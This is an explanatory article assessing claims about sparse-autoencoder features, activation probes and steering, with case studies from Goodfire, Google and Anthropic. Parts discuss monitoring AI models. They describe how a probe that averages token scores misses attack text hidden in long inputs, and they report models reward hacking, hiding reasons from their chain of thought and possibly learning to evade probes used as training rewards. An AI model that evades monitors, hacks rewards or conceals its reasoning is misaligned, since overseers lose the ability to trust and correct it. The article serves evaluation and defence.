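In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied the first letters of words, where anyone can check the right answer. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, they found separate features for words starting with "L" and words starting with "l". To detect such splits, they trained a probe on the best feature for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a split when an extra feature raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. (F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which gives 0.67 for the retailer's feature.) Splitting does little harm if the customer finds all the resulting features, and here they have obvious names.

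Absorption is harder to notice. Another of the Gemma SAEs had a feature that seemed to stand for "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. It was active on most words starting with S but not on "short", although the model can spell that word. Instead, a second feature, for the word "short", was active. Its direction pointed about a fifth as much towards "starts with S" as the main feature's did, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching off this second feature had a large effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" part of its direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

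This happens because of the sparsity penalty. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The activation for "short" is s + w, and the activation for another word starting with S, such as "sun", is s (ignoring everything else about the word). The natural dictionary has one feature that detects s and adds s to the reconstruction, and another that does the same for w. On "short", both features have the value 1, for a total of 2.

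An SAE can do better by changing the weights. Feature 1 still adds s but now detects s − w. Feature 2 still detects w but now adds w + s. On "short", feature 1's value is (s − w) · (s + w) = 1 − 1 = 0, and feature 2's value is 1. The reconstruction is w + s, which is exactly right. On "sun", feature 1's value is 1 and feature 2's is 0, which is also exactly right. The reconstruction error stays at zero, but the total on "short" drops from 2 to 1, so the loss is lower. (If the penalty also counts the lengths of the directions, as in the formula given earlier, the total drops to about 1.41.)

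Chanin and colleagues prove that training has a smooth path to this solution. They let feature 1 detect s − δw and feature 2 add w + δs, where δ runs from 0 for no absorption to 1 for full absorption. The average penalty from the two features is p(2 − δ) + q, where p is how often the narrow concept occurs and q is how often the broad one occurs without it. This penalty falls steadily as δ rises, so training pushes towards absorption whenever one concept always implies another. They also trained small SAEs on artificial data with four known concepts. The SAEs recovered all four when the concepts occurred independently, but showed absorption when one occurred only with another. When the narrow concept occurred without the broad one 5% of the time, absorption was partial, with the broad feature's value dropping from 1.00 to 0.67 when both concepts were present.

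They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and it was worse in wider and sparser dictionaries. No SAE matched an ordinary probe at recognising first letters. Their measure probably understates the problem, since it counts only cases where the main feature doesn't activate at all and a single other feature clearly takes over. It also stops working in later layers. *SAEBench* (2025) uses a modified version that doesn't depend on switching features off, and aptly describes the results as "gerrymandered latents" ("latent" is another word for an SAE's feature). The proof applies to any pair of concepts where one implies the other, which is common among business categories, so absorption could matter for refunds or fraud even though spelling is an artificial task. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*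 (2026) extends the test from first letters to families of concepts.

For the retailer, a feature labelled "customer asks for a refund" might not activate on refund requests about cancelled flights, because a "cancelled flight" feature has absorbed it. Rewording the label doesn't help much, since an accurate label would have to list the exceptions, which nobody knows without testing for them.

### One dictionary among many

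Well-trained SAEs can learn different features from the same model, so a vendor cannot assume that one SAE's features are the model's own list of concepts. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes by moving features between them, a method they call stitching. They matched features by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE for GPT-2, 657 had no close match in an SAE half the size, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding such features to the smaller SAE generally improved its reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had left out information.

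A larger dictionary can also combine a smaller one's features instead of adding new information. For example, if a model represents three colours and three shapes, a small SAE could use six features, with two active for a blue square. A larger SAE could use nine, one for each combination, with only one active at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary even though it contains no more information.

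To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, or "meta-SAE", on the feature directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. The meta-SAE broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts related to science, fame, Germany, space, electricity and words starting with a capital E. It broke an Android feature into parts related to mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions. The group studied only two models and no very large SAEs, so the results don't show how an SAE with tens of millions of features would behave.

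Even two SAEs of the same size can differ, because each starts training from random weights set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seeds. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a feature as shared if its cosine similarity with its partner was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder. Only 30% of features were shared for Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, and 42% for the much smaller Pythia 160M, with about 33,000. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

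Some of the unshared features had good labels. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87. The feature paired with it in the other SAE was for fragments inside longer words, and the two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. A law firm searching the second SAE's catalogue might have concluded that the model had no concept of these abbreviated country names.

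The overlap depends on how the SAE is built and trained. It was higher for SAEs trained with the penalty described earlier than for TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs with that penalty found that over 90% of features were shared. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. The 30% figure is therefore not an estimate for Goodfire's catalogues, which came from different SAEs. Goodfire could measure the overlap in its own features by training a second SAE with another seed.

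### Random models and random dictionaries

A scientist who gets a positive result on a real sample should run the same test on a control sample where the effect can't exist. For SAEs, one such control is a language model with random weights. Label scores can look good even for that model, as reconstruction scores did for the random image models.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with randomised weights. They labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in small models. In another control, they replaced each token's starting vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared, and the scores fell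 nearly to chance.

As that last control suggests, a random network still responds consistently to the word "sofa", so an SAE can find a feature for it, and "the word 'sofa'" is then a true label. The features from random models were more often tied to one or a few tokens. In the trained model, features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, as one would expect if the model was building more abstract concepts. So a high score can show that a label describes the text that activates the feature, but not that the model has learned anything about the concept.

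Another control keeps the trained model but restricts what the SAE can learn. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed either the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values. In a third version, called soft-frozen, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. For one common type of SAE, labels scored an average of 0.88 for the soft-frozen version and 0.90 for the fully trained one.

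This result is striking, but the dictionaries were not fully random. A similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees. Almost all random directions in the model's 2,304-dimensional space are close to 90 degrees apart, so a turn of 37 degrees towards a useful direction is a lot of learning. The fully fixed versions did worse. With a random encoder, only about 30% of the features had label scores above 0.7. SAEs with either half fixed explained about 60% of the variance, compared with 85% for a fully trained SAE of another common type and 79% for the soft-frozen version of that type. Paulo and colleagues also found that an SAE with no training at all had a median detection score of 0.54, barely above the score for random labels. Label scores can therefore identify a useless dictionary, but they don't reliably distinguish a partly random one from a fully trained one. Korznikov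 and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs and not "a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

### Is a non-unique catalogue still useful?

An SAE's features can be useful even if they aren't the only way to divide up a model's activations, just as postcodes and electoral districts are both useful ways to divide up a country. Leask and colleagues make a similar point and advise people to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose call an SAE's features a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations. If the feature finds refund requests in the retailer's messages well enough, it doesn't matter whether another seed would have produced the same feature.

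Newer evidence also indicates that the unstable part of a dictionary matters less than its size suggests. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar counterpart in an independently trained SAE. The stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while the unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. Some unstable features also seem to be different ways of dividing up the same small region of activation space, and that region does reappear from one seed to the next. These findings make the low overlap figures less alarming for a customer who needs a common, influential concept, but they offer less reassurance to one who needs a rare concept.

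None of this supports stronger claims, such as Goodfire's about access to a model's "internal thoughts". If different seeds give different lists of features, no single list can be the model's thoughts, although it may be a decent description of some of them. A list that changes with the seed also can't support a claim of completeness, such as "we searched every feature and found nothing about deception". Calling the list useful is a claim about a task, so a vendor who defends it that way has to provide a downstream test with a baseline.

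### Searching a catalogue

When a customer types "refund" into a vendor's search box, the search compares the query with the feature labels and returns the closest match, which may be one of several partial features. The passages on the feature's page will fit the label well because they were chosen for activating the feature, but the page omits refund requests that don't activate it. Chanin and colleagues say this creates a "false sense of understanding", and a customer probably can't avoid it by browsing.

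A search with no results is even easier to misread, because the concept may be present under another name, split into narrower features, spread across features for other things, or missing from this dictionary but present in another. Goodfire also removed some sensitive features from its catalogue. Rare concepts are especially likely to be missing. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known concepts, some common and others very rare, and gave each SAE exactly 3,200 features. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the concepts and the fourth recovered 43%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. Nearly all the recovered concepts were among the most common. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose, but fraud and sabotage are rare in most text, so an empty search for them is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent them.

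If the retailer's software uses feature 4,127 and the vendor trains a new SAE, feature 4,127 in the new SAE will probably be something unrelated. Matching by label is safer than matching by number, but two features with the same label can have different exceptions, so the retailer has to measure precision and recall again. If the vendor only rewrites the labels, the feature's behaviour stays the same, and the retailer can keep its old figures as long as it keeps the old number. Goodfire released its Llama SAEs as open source, so a customer can keep a fixed copy.

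### Checks before relying on a label

The customer should first record the exact versions of the model, the SAE and the label. They should then write down what counts as an instance of the concept before looking at any activations, because it's tempting to adjust the definition later to fit whatever the feature does.

An evaluator can estimate precision by taking a few hundred of the customer's own texts that activate the feature, chosen at random rather than by activation strength, and having people judge whether they fit the label without seeing the activation values. If the software will use a threshold, the sample should include only texts above it. To estimate recall, the evaluator can collect texts known to contain the concept from a source independent of the feature, and count how many activate it. With 200 texts and a recall of 60%, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points.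 The collection should include unusual wordings and narrow subtypes, because absorption tends to make a feature miss these.

The customer should also test near misses. For refunds, these could be messages about exchanges, questions about the refund policy, and complaints from people who say they don't want their money back. These tests show whether the feature responds to requests for refunds or just to the word "refund".

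If recall is low, the customer can check which other features are active on the missed texts, add them one at a time to a small probe, as Chanin and colleagues did, and see whether F1 rises on texts that weren't used to choose them. The customer can then train an ordinary probe on the raw activations with the same examples. If this second probe recognises the missed cases, the activations contain information that the catalogue entry doesn't capture, and the customer may prefer to use the probe.

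A vendor that advertises an average label score should also report the same pipeline's scores on a randomised model and on a partly random dictionary. It should train at least one more SAE with a different seed and report whether the features the customer depends on reappear. These checks need access to the model's weights and some computing time, so it is more reasonable to expect them from the vendor than from the customer.

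The tests so far check what activates a feature, so anyone who plans to steer with it also needs to test how it changes the model's output. The tester generates text from the same prompts with and without the intervention, then asks people who don't know which is which to pick the version that matches the label. If they do no better than chance, the label may still accurately describe the inputs that activate the feature, but it can't be used to predict the effect of steering with it.

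## Checking a detector built on a model's internals

A customer who only wants to detect refund requests or personal data can skip the catalogue and buy a detector trained for that one purpose. Its seller may make two claims, either of which can be true without the other. The first is that a detector works better using a model's activations than using the text. To test this, a buyer needs to compare the detector with one that uses only the text, such as an LLM judge (a language model asked to classify the text) or a small fine-tuned classifier. The second is that SAE features are better inputs for the detector than raw activations. Testing this requires a comparison with a plain probe trained on the raw activations from the same examples.

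### Rakuten's personal-data detector

Rakuten wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from English and Japanese messages to its AI agents before further processing. Missing a piece of personal data was the worst kind of error. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) gives the technical account.

The detector reads the activations of a "sidecar", a copy of Llama 3.1 8B that runs alongside the main model. Goodfire trained an SAE with 32,768 features on one of the sidecar's middle layers, using web text that included Japanese. It then trained a classifier to sort every token into one of five classes, four for the kinds of personal data and one for everything else. All the training messages were synthetic. Goodfire tested on three sets of messages: synthetic ones like the training data, a mix partly rewritten to resemble Rakuten's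 traffic, and real ones from production.

It scored the detectors on whole items, such as a full address. An exact match requires the right first and last token. A partial match requires the detector to flag at least half the item's tokens as personal data of any kind. The competitors included plain probes, attention probes (which learn how much weight to give each token) and DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that Goodfire fine-tuned for the task.

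| SAE probe compared with | Reported result | Other differences |
|---|---|---|
| Plain probes and attention probes on the same Llama model | Higher recall on real messages | Type of classifier |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | Equal recall on exact match, lower on partial match | DeBERTa is much smaller |
| The same Llama model, prompted as a judge | F1 of 96% against 51% | The judge had no training for the task |
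| GPT-5 Mini and Claude Opus 4.1, prompted as judges | Comparable F1 at about 1/10 and 1/500 of the cost | The judges had no training for the task |

Goodfire takes the jump from 51% to 96% as a sign that a model's internals can hold a lot of information that prompting doesn't bring out. That may well be true, but the probe also learned from labelled examples and the prompted model didn't, so the gap combines the benefits of reading activations and of training. Fine-tuning the same Llama model on the same examples would separate the two. The closest comparison in the study is DeBERTa, which was trained but worked from the text, and it did at least as well as the SAE probe on this task.

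The comparison with stronger judges is about cost. The 500-fold saving is relative to Claude Opus 4.1, but a customer who can get comparable results from GPT-5 Mini has no reason to pay for Opus, so the relevant saving is about tenfold. That is still a lot of money for a company that checks every message, but it comes from using a small model, and Goodfire says plain probes on the same model would save just as much. DeBERTa is smaller still and might well cost less than either method.

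Goodfire's sales version, *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, puts the saving at "15–500x", although the research post gives 10 as the lower figure. It also claims "best-in-class recall" but leaves out DeBERTa, which had higher recall on partial matches. The 44 million in the title are Rakuten's monthly users in Japan. Rakuten deployed the detector on its agent platform, which could have far fewer users.

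A buyer would also want to know how much personal data the detector misses. Goodfire shows recall on real messages in charts, but doesn't say in the text what the figures are or which test set produced the F1 of 96%. With an F1 of 96%, recall could be as low as 0.96 ÷ (2 − 0.96), or about 92%, if every flag is correct. At that recall, the detector would miss about 770 of every 10,000 phone numbers and addresses.

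Goodfire says in its own post that in some contexts people shouldn't choose a probe over a fine-tuned classifier. It argues that probes are flexible. Once a sidecar is running, a customer can add a probe for another kind of data at almost no extra running cost and without changing the existing probes. This is a good reason to want probes, but probes without an SAE have the same advantage. The SAE does make a probe easier to inspect, and Goodfire said the features were very interpretable in its early checks, but it didn't report those results.

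### Do SAE features beat a plain probe?

Goodfire was surprised that its SAE probes beat plain ones, because most earlier work suggested the opposite. Kantamneni and colleagues ran the broadest test, using 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They did most of their experiments on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main ones on Llama 3.1 8B. As baselines, they trained classifiers on raw activations with five standard methods, from logistic regression to small neural networks, and tried ten settings for each.

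With up to 1,024 balanced training examples per task, validation data favoured an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks. Adding SAE probes to the toolkit slightly lowered the average test score all the same. This didn't surprise the researchers, who expected readable features to help most when good data are scarce, so they made the tasks harder in four ways:

- They cut the training set to as few as two examples.
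- They varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%.
- They flipped up to half of the training labels at random.
- They tested on examples unlike the training data, for instance in another language or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures.

SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in the first three settings. In the last setting, which used eight datasets, they often did worse than logistic regression on raw activations. The researchers suspected that some features were picking up accidental patterns, so they dropped the ones a language model had ranked as less relevant. On two of the three tasks they tested, keeping only the top feature raised the AUC, by 0.024 and 0.052. The readable features therefore helped diagnose the probe, even though it was no better than the other methods.

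These are AUC scores, which measure the chance that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A deployed detector needs a fixed threshold, and a detector with a high AUC can still perform poorly at that threshold. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless messages form two bell curves of equal width, and the AUC is 0.97. If the threshold allows a false positive rate of 1%, the detector catches about 63% of harmful messages. At 0.1%, it catches about 33%. So a small difference in AUC could matter a lot to a company that can tolerate very few false alarms. An average over 113 tasks doesn't show which probe is better for that company.

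Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results in a March 2025 post by Smith and colleagues. They tested SAE probes on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, and Goodfire cites the post as evidence that SAE probes generalise less well than plain ones to unfamiliar data. The team announced in the post's title that it was giving SAE research lower priority. The post and the sparse-probing paper aren't fully independent, because they share two authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, but the favourable result comes from a company that sells the method.

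### Does the shift from synthetic to real data explain the difference?

Goodfire first suggests that moving from synthetic to real messages is a different and probably larger change than those in earlier studies. Its own data provide some support for this, since the SAE probes lost much less accuracy than the plain probes when applied to real messages.

However, even when the test messages resembled the training messages, SAE probes beat plain probes in Japanese and in the mixed-language setting, but not in English. (The Japanese result used a different SAE and a slightly different version of Llama, so the comparison between languages is rough.) The English result agrees with what Kantamneni and colleagues found, which suggests that language matters at least as much as the shift. Llama 3.1 8B doesn't officially support Japanese, and Goodfire had trained its main SAE partly on Japanese text.

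Some plain probes trained on synthetic data also work on real data. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes probes trained on synthetic conversations to recognise when an answer might lead to serious harm. They generalised well to varied real-world data and performed about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors. These probes judged whole interactions, a task that may transfer more easily than finding the exact end of an address.

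Goodfire also notes that it classified individual tokens, while the earlier studies classified whole prompts, and that it used a smaller dictionary, with 8 features per activation dimension compared with 32 in most previous work. A larger dictionary splits concepts into narrower features, so a probe trained on few examples may rely on one of them and miss related cases, much as happens with absorption.

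The two tests of label noise measured different things. Kantamneni and colleagues changed labels from yes to no. Goodfire changed the type of some personal data, for example from a name to a phone number, but still labeled every affected token as personal data. Its SAE probes performed better than its plain probes with these errors, which doesn't contradict a finding about yes-or-no errors.

The classifiers differed as well. Goodfire used a random forest (a collection of decision trees) on the SAE features and XGBoost, another tree-based method, on the raw activations, because each had performed best with its inputs. It doesn't say which data it used to compare them. If it used scores on synthetic messages, it may have picked a raw-activation probe that fitted those messages too closely. Goodfire also reports results for a random forest on raw activations, which makes the comparison fairer,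 and its attention probes also did worse than the SAE probes on real messages.

The studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because Kantamneni and colleagues also found individual datasets on which SAE probes did better, and Rakuten's could be another. Finding out why the results differ would require training both kinds of probe on real and synthetic messages, in English and Japanese, with the same classifiers throughout. A customer can choose a probe without knowing the reason. Once the activations are available, training a plain probe as well takes little extra work, and the customer can use whichever does better on real messages.

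### What Google and Anthropic use

Google has deployed probes in versions of Gemini that the public uses. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which aimed to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because attackers and defenders ask very similar questions.

The simplest probe scores every token and takes the average, which fails on long inputs. Suppose each attack token scores 5, every other token scores −1, and the alarm goes off above 0. In a 40-token prompt with 20 attack tokens, the average is 2, and the probe flags it. If an attacker hides the same 20 tokens in a 10,000-token document, the average is −0.99, and the probe misses the attack. According to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* (January 2026), simple averaging probes missed 99% of the long attacks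 in Google's tests.

Taking the highest score instead of the average catches the hidden attack, but one stray token can then set off the alarm. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected averages scores over a moving window of ten tokens, weighting some tokens more than others, and takes the highest average. If the weights are equal, a lone token with a score of 5 among nine ordinary ones gives −0.4 and no alarm, while ten attack tokens in a row give 5. The probe could handle long inputs even though the group had trained it only on shorter ones, which avoided a more than tenfold increase in training cost.

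Their best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro when prompted as judges, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. The saving comes mainly from reusing activations that Gemini has already computed to answer the user. Rakuten's detector doesn't get this saving, because its sidecar is an extra model that has to process every message. A seller's promise of "near-zero latency", a phrase from Latent Space's introduction to the Goodfire interview, makes most sense when the probe uses a model that is already running. If personal data must be removed before a message goes to an outside provider, that provider's model can't start until the sidecar finishes.

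Google also combined the probe with an LLM judge. The probe clears prompts with very low scores and flags those with very high scores, and the judge decides the rest. Sending about 8% of prompts to the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave a lower error rate than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide. This error rate is a weighted mix of missed attacks and false alarms, with the most weight on false alarms in ordinary traffic, so readers can't calculate precision from it. Kramár and colleagues report that their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the detector.

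Anthropic described a similar design in a 2025 post on its Alignment Science blog, reporting that linear probes could match a separate classifier about 2% the size of the main model. Its best method added one layer's worth of computation and did slightly better than a separate classifier that increased computation by about 25%. The company warned that these results might change if attackers adapt.

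*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) presents Anthropic's newer safeguards. A first classifier that needs little computation screens every exchange, and a more accurate one examines whatever the first one flags. The first classifier can raise many false alarms, because a flag leads to a second look instead of a refusal. This arrangement, together with other improvements, cut the computation required by a factor of 5.4 at similar robustness. The researchers then trained linear probes on the model's activations and found that a probe combined with a separate classifier performed better. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, testers spent over 1,700 hours attacking the safeguards and found no universal jailbreak, a single method that generally defeats them. They found vulnerabilities at a rate of one per 200,000 queries.

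Both companies' detectors use probes on raw activations and don't depend on a feature catalogue, so their results don't support a claim that SAE features improve detection. The results are strong evidence that monitoring a model at scale by reading its internals can take little compute. Adding a classifier that reads the text improved the results, which is evidence against treating probes as a replacement for reading it.

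A researcher who worked on both the sparse-probing study and the Gemini probes recommends in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* using an LLM rather than a probe for most classification. But a probe is attractive when the volume is enormous, when the model's written output may conceal something, or when a concept is easier to convey with examples than with a prompt. A company that checks a few thousand documents a month is probably better off with an LLM.

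### False alarms when harm is rare

In October 2026, Goodfire offered a monitor on Baseten, a platform that runs AI models for other companies. Press summaries reported a detection rate of 94% with a false positive rate of 8.7%, and later 93% with 5.5%. The detector's value also depends on how common harmful sessions are.

Let π be the share of sessions that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. The precision is then

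precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

If 1,000 of a million sessions are harmful, the monitor, at 93% detection, flags 930 of them and misses 70. At a false positive rate of 5.5%, it also flags 54,945 of the 999,000 harmless sessions. Only 930 of the 55,875 flagged sessions are harmful, a precision of about 1.7%. At two minutes per flagged session, staff would need nearly 1,900 hours to review them all. With the earlier figures, the precision would be about 1.1%. The later version misses ten more harmful sessions per million but raises about 32,000 fewer false alarms, so it is probably the better detector for most customers.

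For half the flags to be right at the same detection rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. A second stage can bring the rate much closer to that. Suppose an LLM judge reviews every flagged session and keeps 90% of the harmful ones. The table shows two invented rates at which it wrongly keeps harmless ones.

| Sessions flagged | Harmful | Harmless | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
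| By the probe | 930 | 54,945 | 1.7% |
| After a judge that keeps 2% of the false alarms | 837 | 1,099 | 43% |
| After a judge that keeps 10% of the false alarms | 837 | 5,495 | 13% |

The judge reads fewer than 6% of the sessions, so most of the cost saving remains. But detection falls from 93% to 83.7%, because the judge misses 93 of the sessions that the probe caught and can't recover the 70 that the probe missed. The higher error rate may be more realistic, because the harmless sessions that a probe wrongly flags are often unusual, and the judge will wrongly flag some of them too. A buyer therefore needs the judge's error rate measured on the sessions that the probe flags, not on ordinary traffic. Google's design has a further gap, since a harmless prompt with a very high probe score never reaches the judge.

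A buyer of the Baseten monitor therefore has to find out which part of the system the published rates describe. A false positive rate of 5.5% is reasonable for a probe that passes its flags to a judge, but if it describes the complete system, a customer whose sessions are rarely harmful would get tens of thousands of false alarms per million sessions. The buyer also needs to see the test set, because a false positive rate measured on casual chat could greatly understate the rate for a customer whose users write security software.

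A detector's false alarm rate depends on whether it is counted per message or per session, and a seller could truthfully advertise either figure. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages, the chance of at least one false alarm in a session of 50 harmless messages is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%, assuming that the errors are independent.

The same detector looks excellent when the behaviour is common. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) found reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended, in 50–96% of attempts by three leading open models on three benchmarks. At a rate of 50%, a detector with 93% detection and 5.5% false positives has a precision of about 94%. However, the paper's definition is broad and includes copying a memorised solution. For a customer who cares only about serious sabotage, the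 base rate would be much lower, and so would the precision.

Goodfire built this detector without a feature catalogue. It found a direction by comparing average activations on simple synthetic code examples, then checked which internet texts activated that direction most. These included passages about computers built to do well on speed tests. This is some evidence that the direction represents gaming a measure in general, but, as is usual with this kind of check, it is limited to the strongest examples.

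Goodfire reports that its probes catch cases of reward hacking that an LLM misses when it reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. If so, this is a better argument for reading internals than lower cost, because a model may leave its real reasons out of the text. A buyer should ask how Goodfire established that the extra cases were not false alarms. One convincing method is to plant known shortcuts in the tasks and record which ones the model takes. The buyer also needs to know how many cases the LLM caught and the probes missed, since using both might catch more than either alone. Goodfire has also used signals from probes as training rewards. A model trained that way could learn to avoid the probes, so their accuracy before training would no longer be a safe guide.

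## Checking claims of control through steering

Unlike a detector, steering changes a model's answers. It is appealing because it is meant to let an engineer adjust one concept inside a model and leave everything else alone. For 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with its Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. If a user asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

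In its announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, Anthropic contrasted the edit with prompting and fine-tuning and called it "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. Anthropic did change one known feature, but the effect was much less precise, because the model brought up the bridge in reply to most questions, relevant or not. This showed well that the feature influences the output, and Anthropic warned users to expect odd behaviour. A company that wants its support bot to sound slightly more formal needs an edit with a smaller effect.

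### What Goodfire offered

Ember's Auto Steer was meant to make such edits easy. Given a request such as "be funny", it generated examples that did and didn't fit, then picked SAE features that distinguished the two groups. This description comes from *Mind the Coherence Gap*, an independent test posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research.

Goodfire made a bolder claim about jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to do what it would normally refuse. Its method, conditional steering, monitors the model's activations for signs of a jailbreak and turns up the refusal feature only when it finds them. According to the Ember launch post, this can "drastically increase the model's robustness to jailbreaks, without affecting performance, latency or cost". Goodfire tested the method on jailbreak prompts from the StrongREJECT dataset, but the text of the post gives no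 figures. Jailbreak prompts can also test only the claim about robustness, because a loss of performance would show up on ordinary requests.

In *Why you should care about AI interpretability*, Bissell (2025) demonstrated steering with Ember live. He gave a Llama model his email address and told it never to reveal the address. The model agreed, then revealed it as soon as he asked. Bissell selected the word "confidential" in the model's earlier reply, looked at the features behind it, and raised one for sensitive information by about 60%. After this change, the model refused. The demo shows that a feature edit can fix a failure, but a single refusal doesn't show how often the fix works, or whether the model would now also refuse to share harmless information, such as a shop's public phone number.

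Bissell also complained that developers often break one instruction when they edit a prompt to fix another. That is a fair point, so a buyer should compare the side effects of steering with those of a prompt rather than with a standard of no side effects.

A seller who promises control through steering has to show that it produces the intended behaviour, changes little else and keeps the text fluent. Steering also needs some advantage over prompting and fine-tuning, which customers already have.

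### AxBench

The largest comparison of this kind is *AxBench*, from a Stanford-led group (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). It tested Gemma 2 2B and 9B at two layers each, using 500 concepts per layer taken from the labels of publicly available SAE features. The task was to make the model work a given concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction.

For every concept, they steered the model on ten instructions at 14 different strengths. They used five of the instructions to choose the best strength and the other five to measure the result. An LLM judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (c), how well it followed the instruction (i) and how fluent it was (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

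S = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f), or 0 if any rating is 0

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), a reply to AxBench, includes some steered answers with their ratings. With a feature for alcohol turned up, the model said that "good evening" in French is "Bonsoir", but added a warning about excessive drinking. The judge gave it 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5. With a feature for China turned up, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. It got 2 for the concept and 1 for fluency, but 0 for the instruction. The harmonic mean is therefore 0, whereas an ordinary average would be 1. A score of 0 seems right, because the answer is useless to someone planning a trip to Montgomery.

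| Method | What it does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Adds an LLM-written instruction to include the concept | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Fine-tunes a small edit to the activations | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Fine-tunes a small set of added weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Steers along a direction trained on labelled examples | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Steers along the average for examples minus the average for counterexamples | 0.239 |
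| SAE | Steers along the direction of the feature with that label | 0.165 |

The lowest possible score above zero is 1, for an answer rated 1 on all three scales. The SAE average of 0.165 therefore means that at least 83% of the SAE-steered answers scored zero because they failed completely on the concept, the instruction or fluency. Prompting averaged about 0.7 on the smaller model, so more than a quarter of its answers must also have scored zero.

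Prompting improved to about 1.07 on the larger model, while the SAE scores stayed between 0.14 and 0.19 on both models. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but better models usually follow instructions better, so prompting is likely to be harder to beat on a current model than on these two from 2024.

Not every method that edits activations did as poorly as SAEs. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, came fairly close to prompting on the smaller model. Unlike an SAE, it needs labelled examples of each concept. A vendor could reasonably sell steering based on directions learned this way instead of a feature catalogue.

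Wu and colleagues themselves raise a strong objection to the SAE score. The concepts came from automatic labels, which may not describe a feature's effect on the output. If a label is wrong, the SAE method steers with the wrong feature, but the prompt is unaffected because it uses only the words of the label. The group tried to correct for this by using labelled examples to pick the feature that best detected each concept. This raised the average AUC for detection from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, to 0.157, so a feature that detects a concept well isn't necessarily good at producing it.

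### What better labels change

Jørgensen and Hansen wanted to know how SAEs would do with better labels. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, including cooking, law and sports, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". They then matched these tags to SAE features of Gemma 2 9B in four steps:

1. For each post, they measured the share of tokens on which a feature was active. If the share was above a threshold, they counted the feature as predicting the tag.
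2. They scored every pairing of a feature and a tag with a version of F1 that adjusts for how common the tag is.
3. They dropped tags with too few posts, along with features that an existing test rated as having little influence on the model's output.
4. They kept the 50 best remaining pairs.

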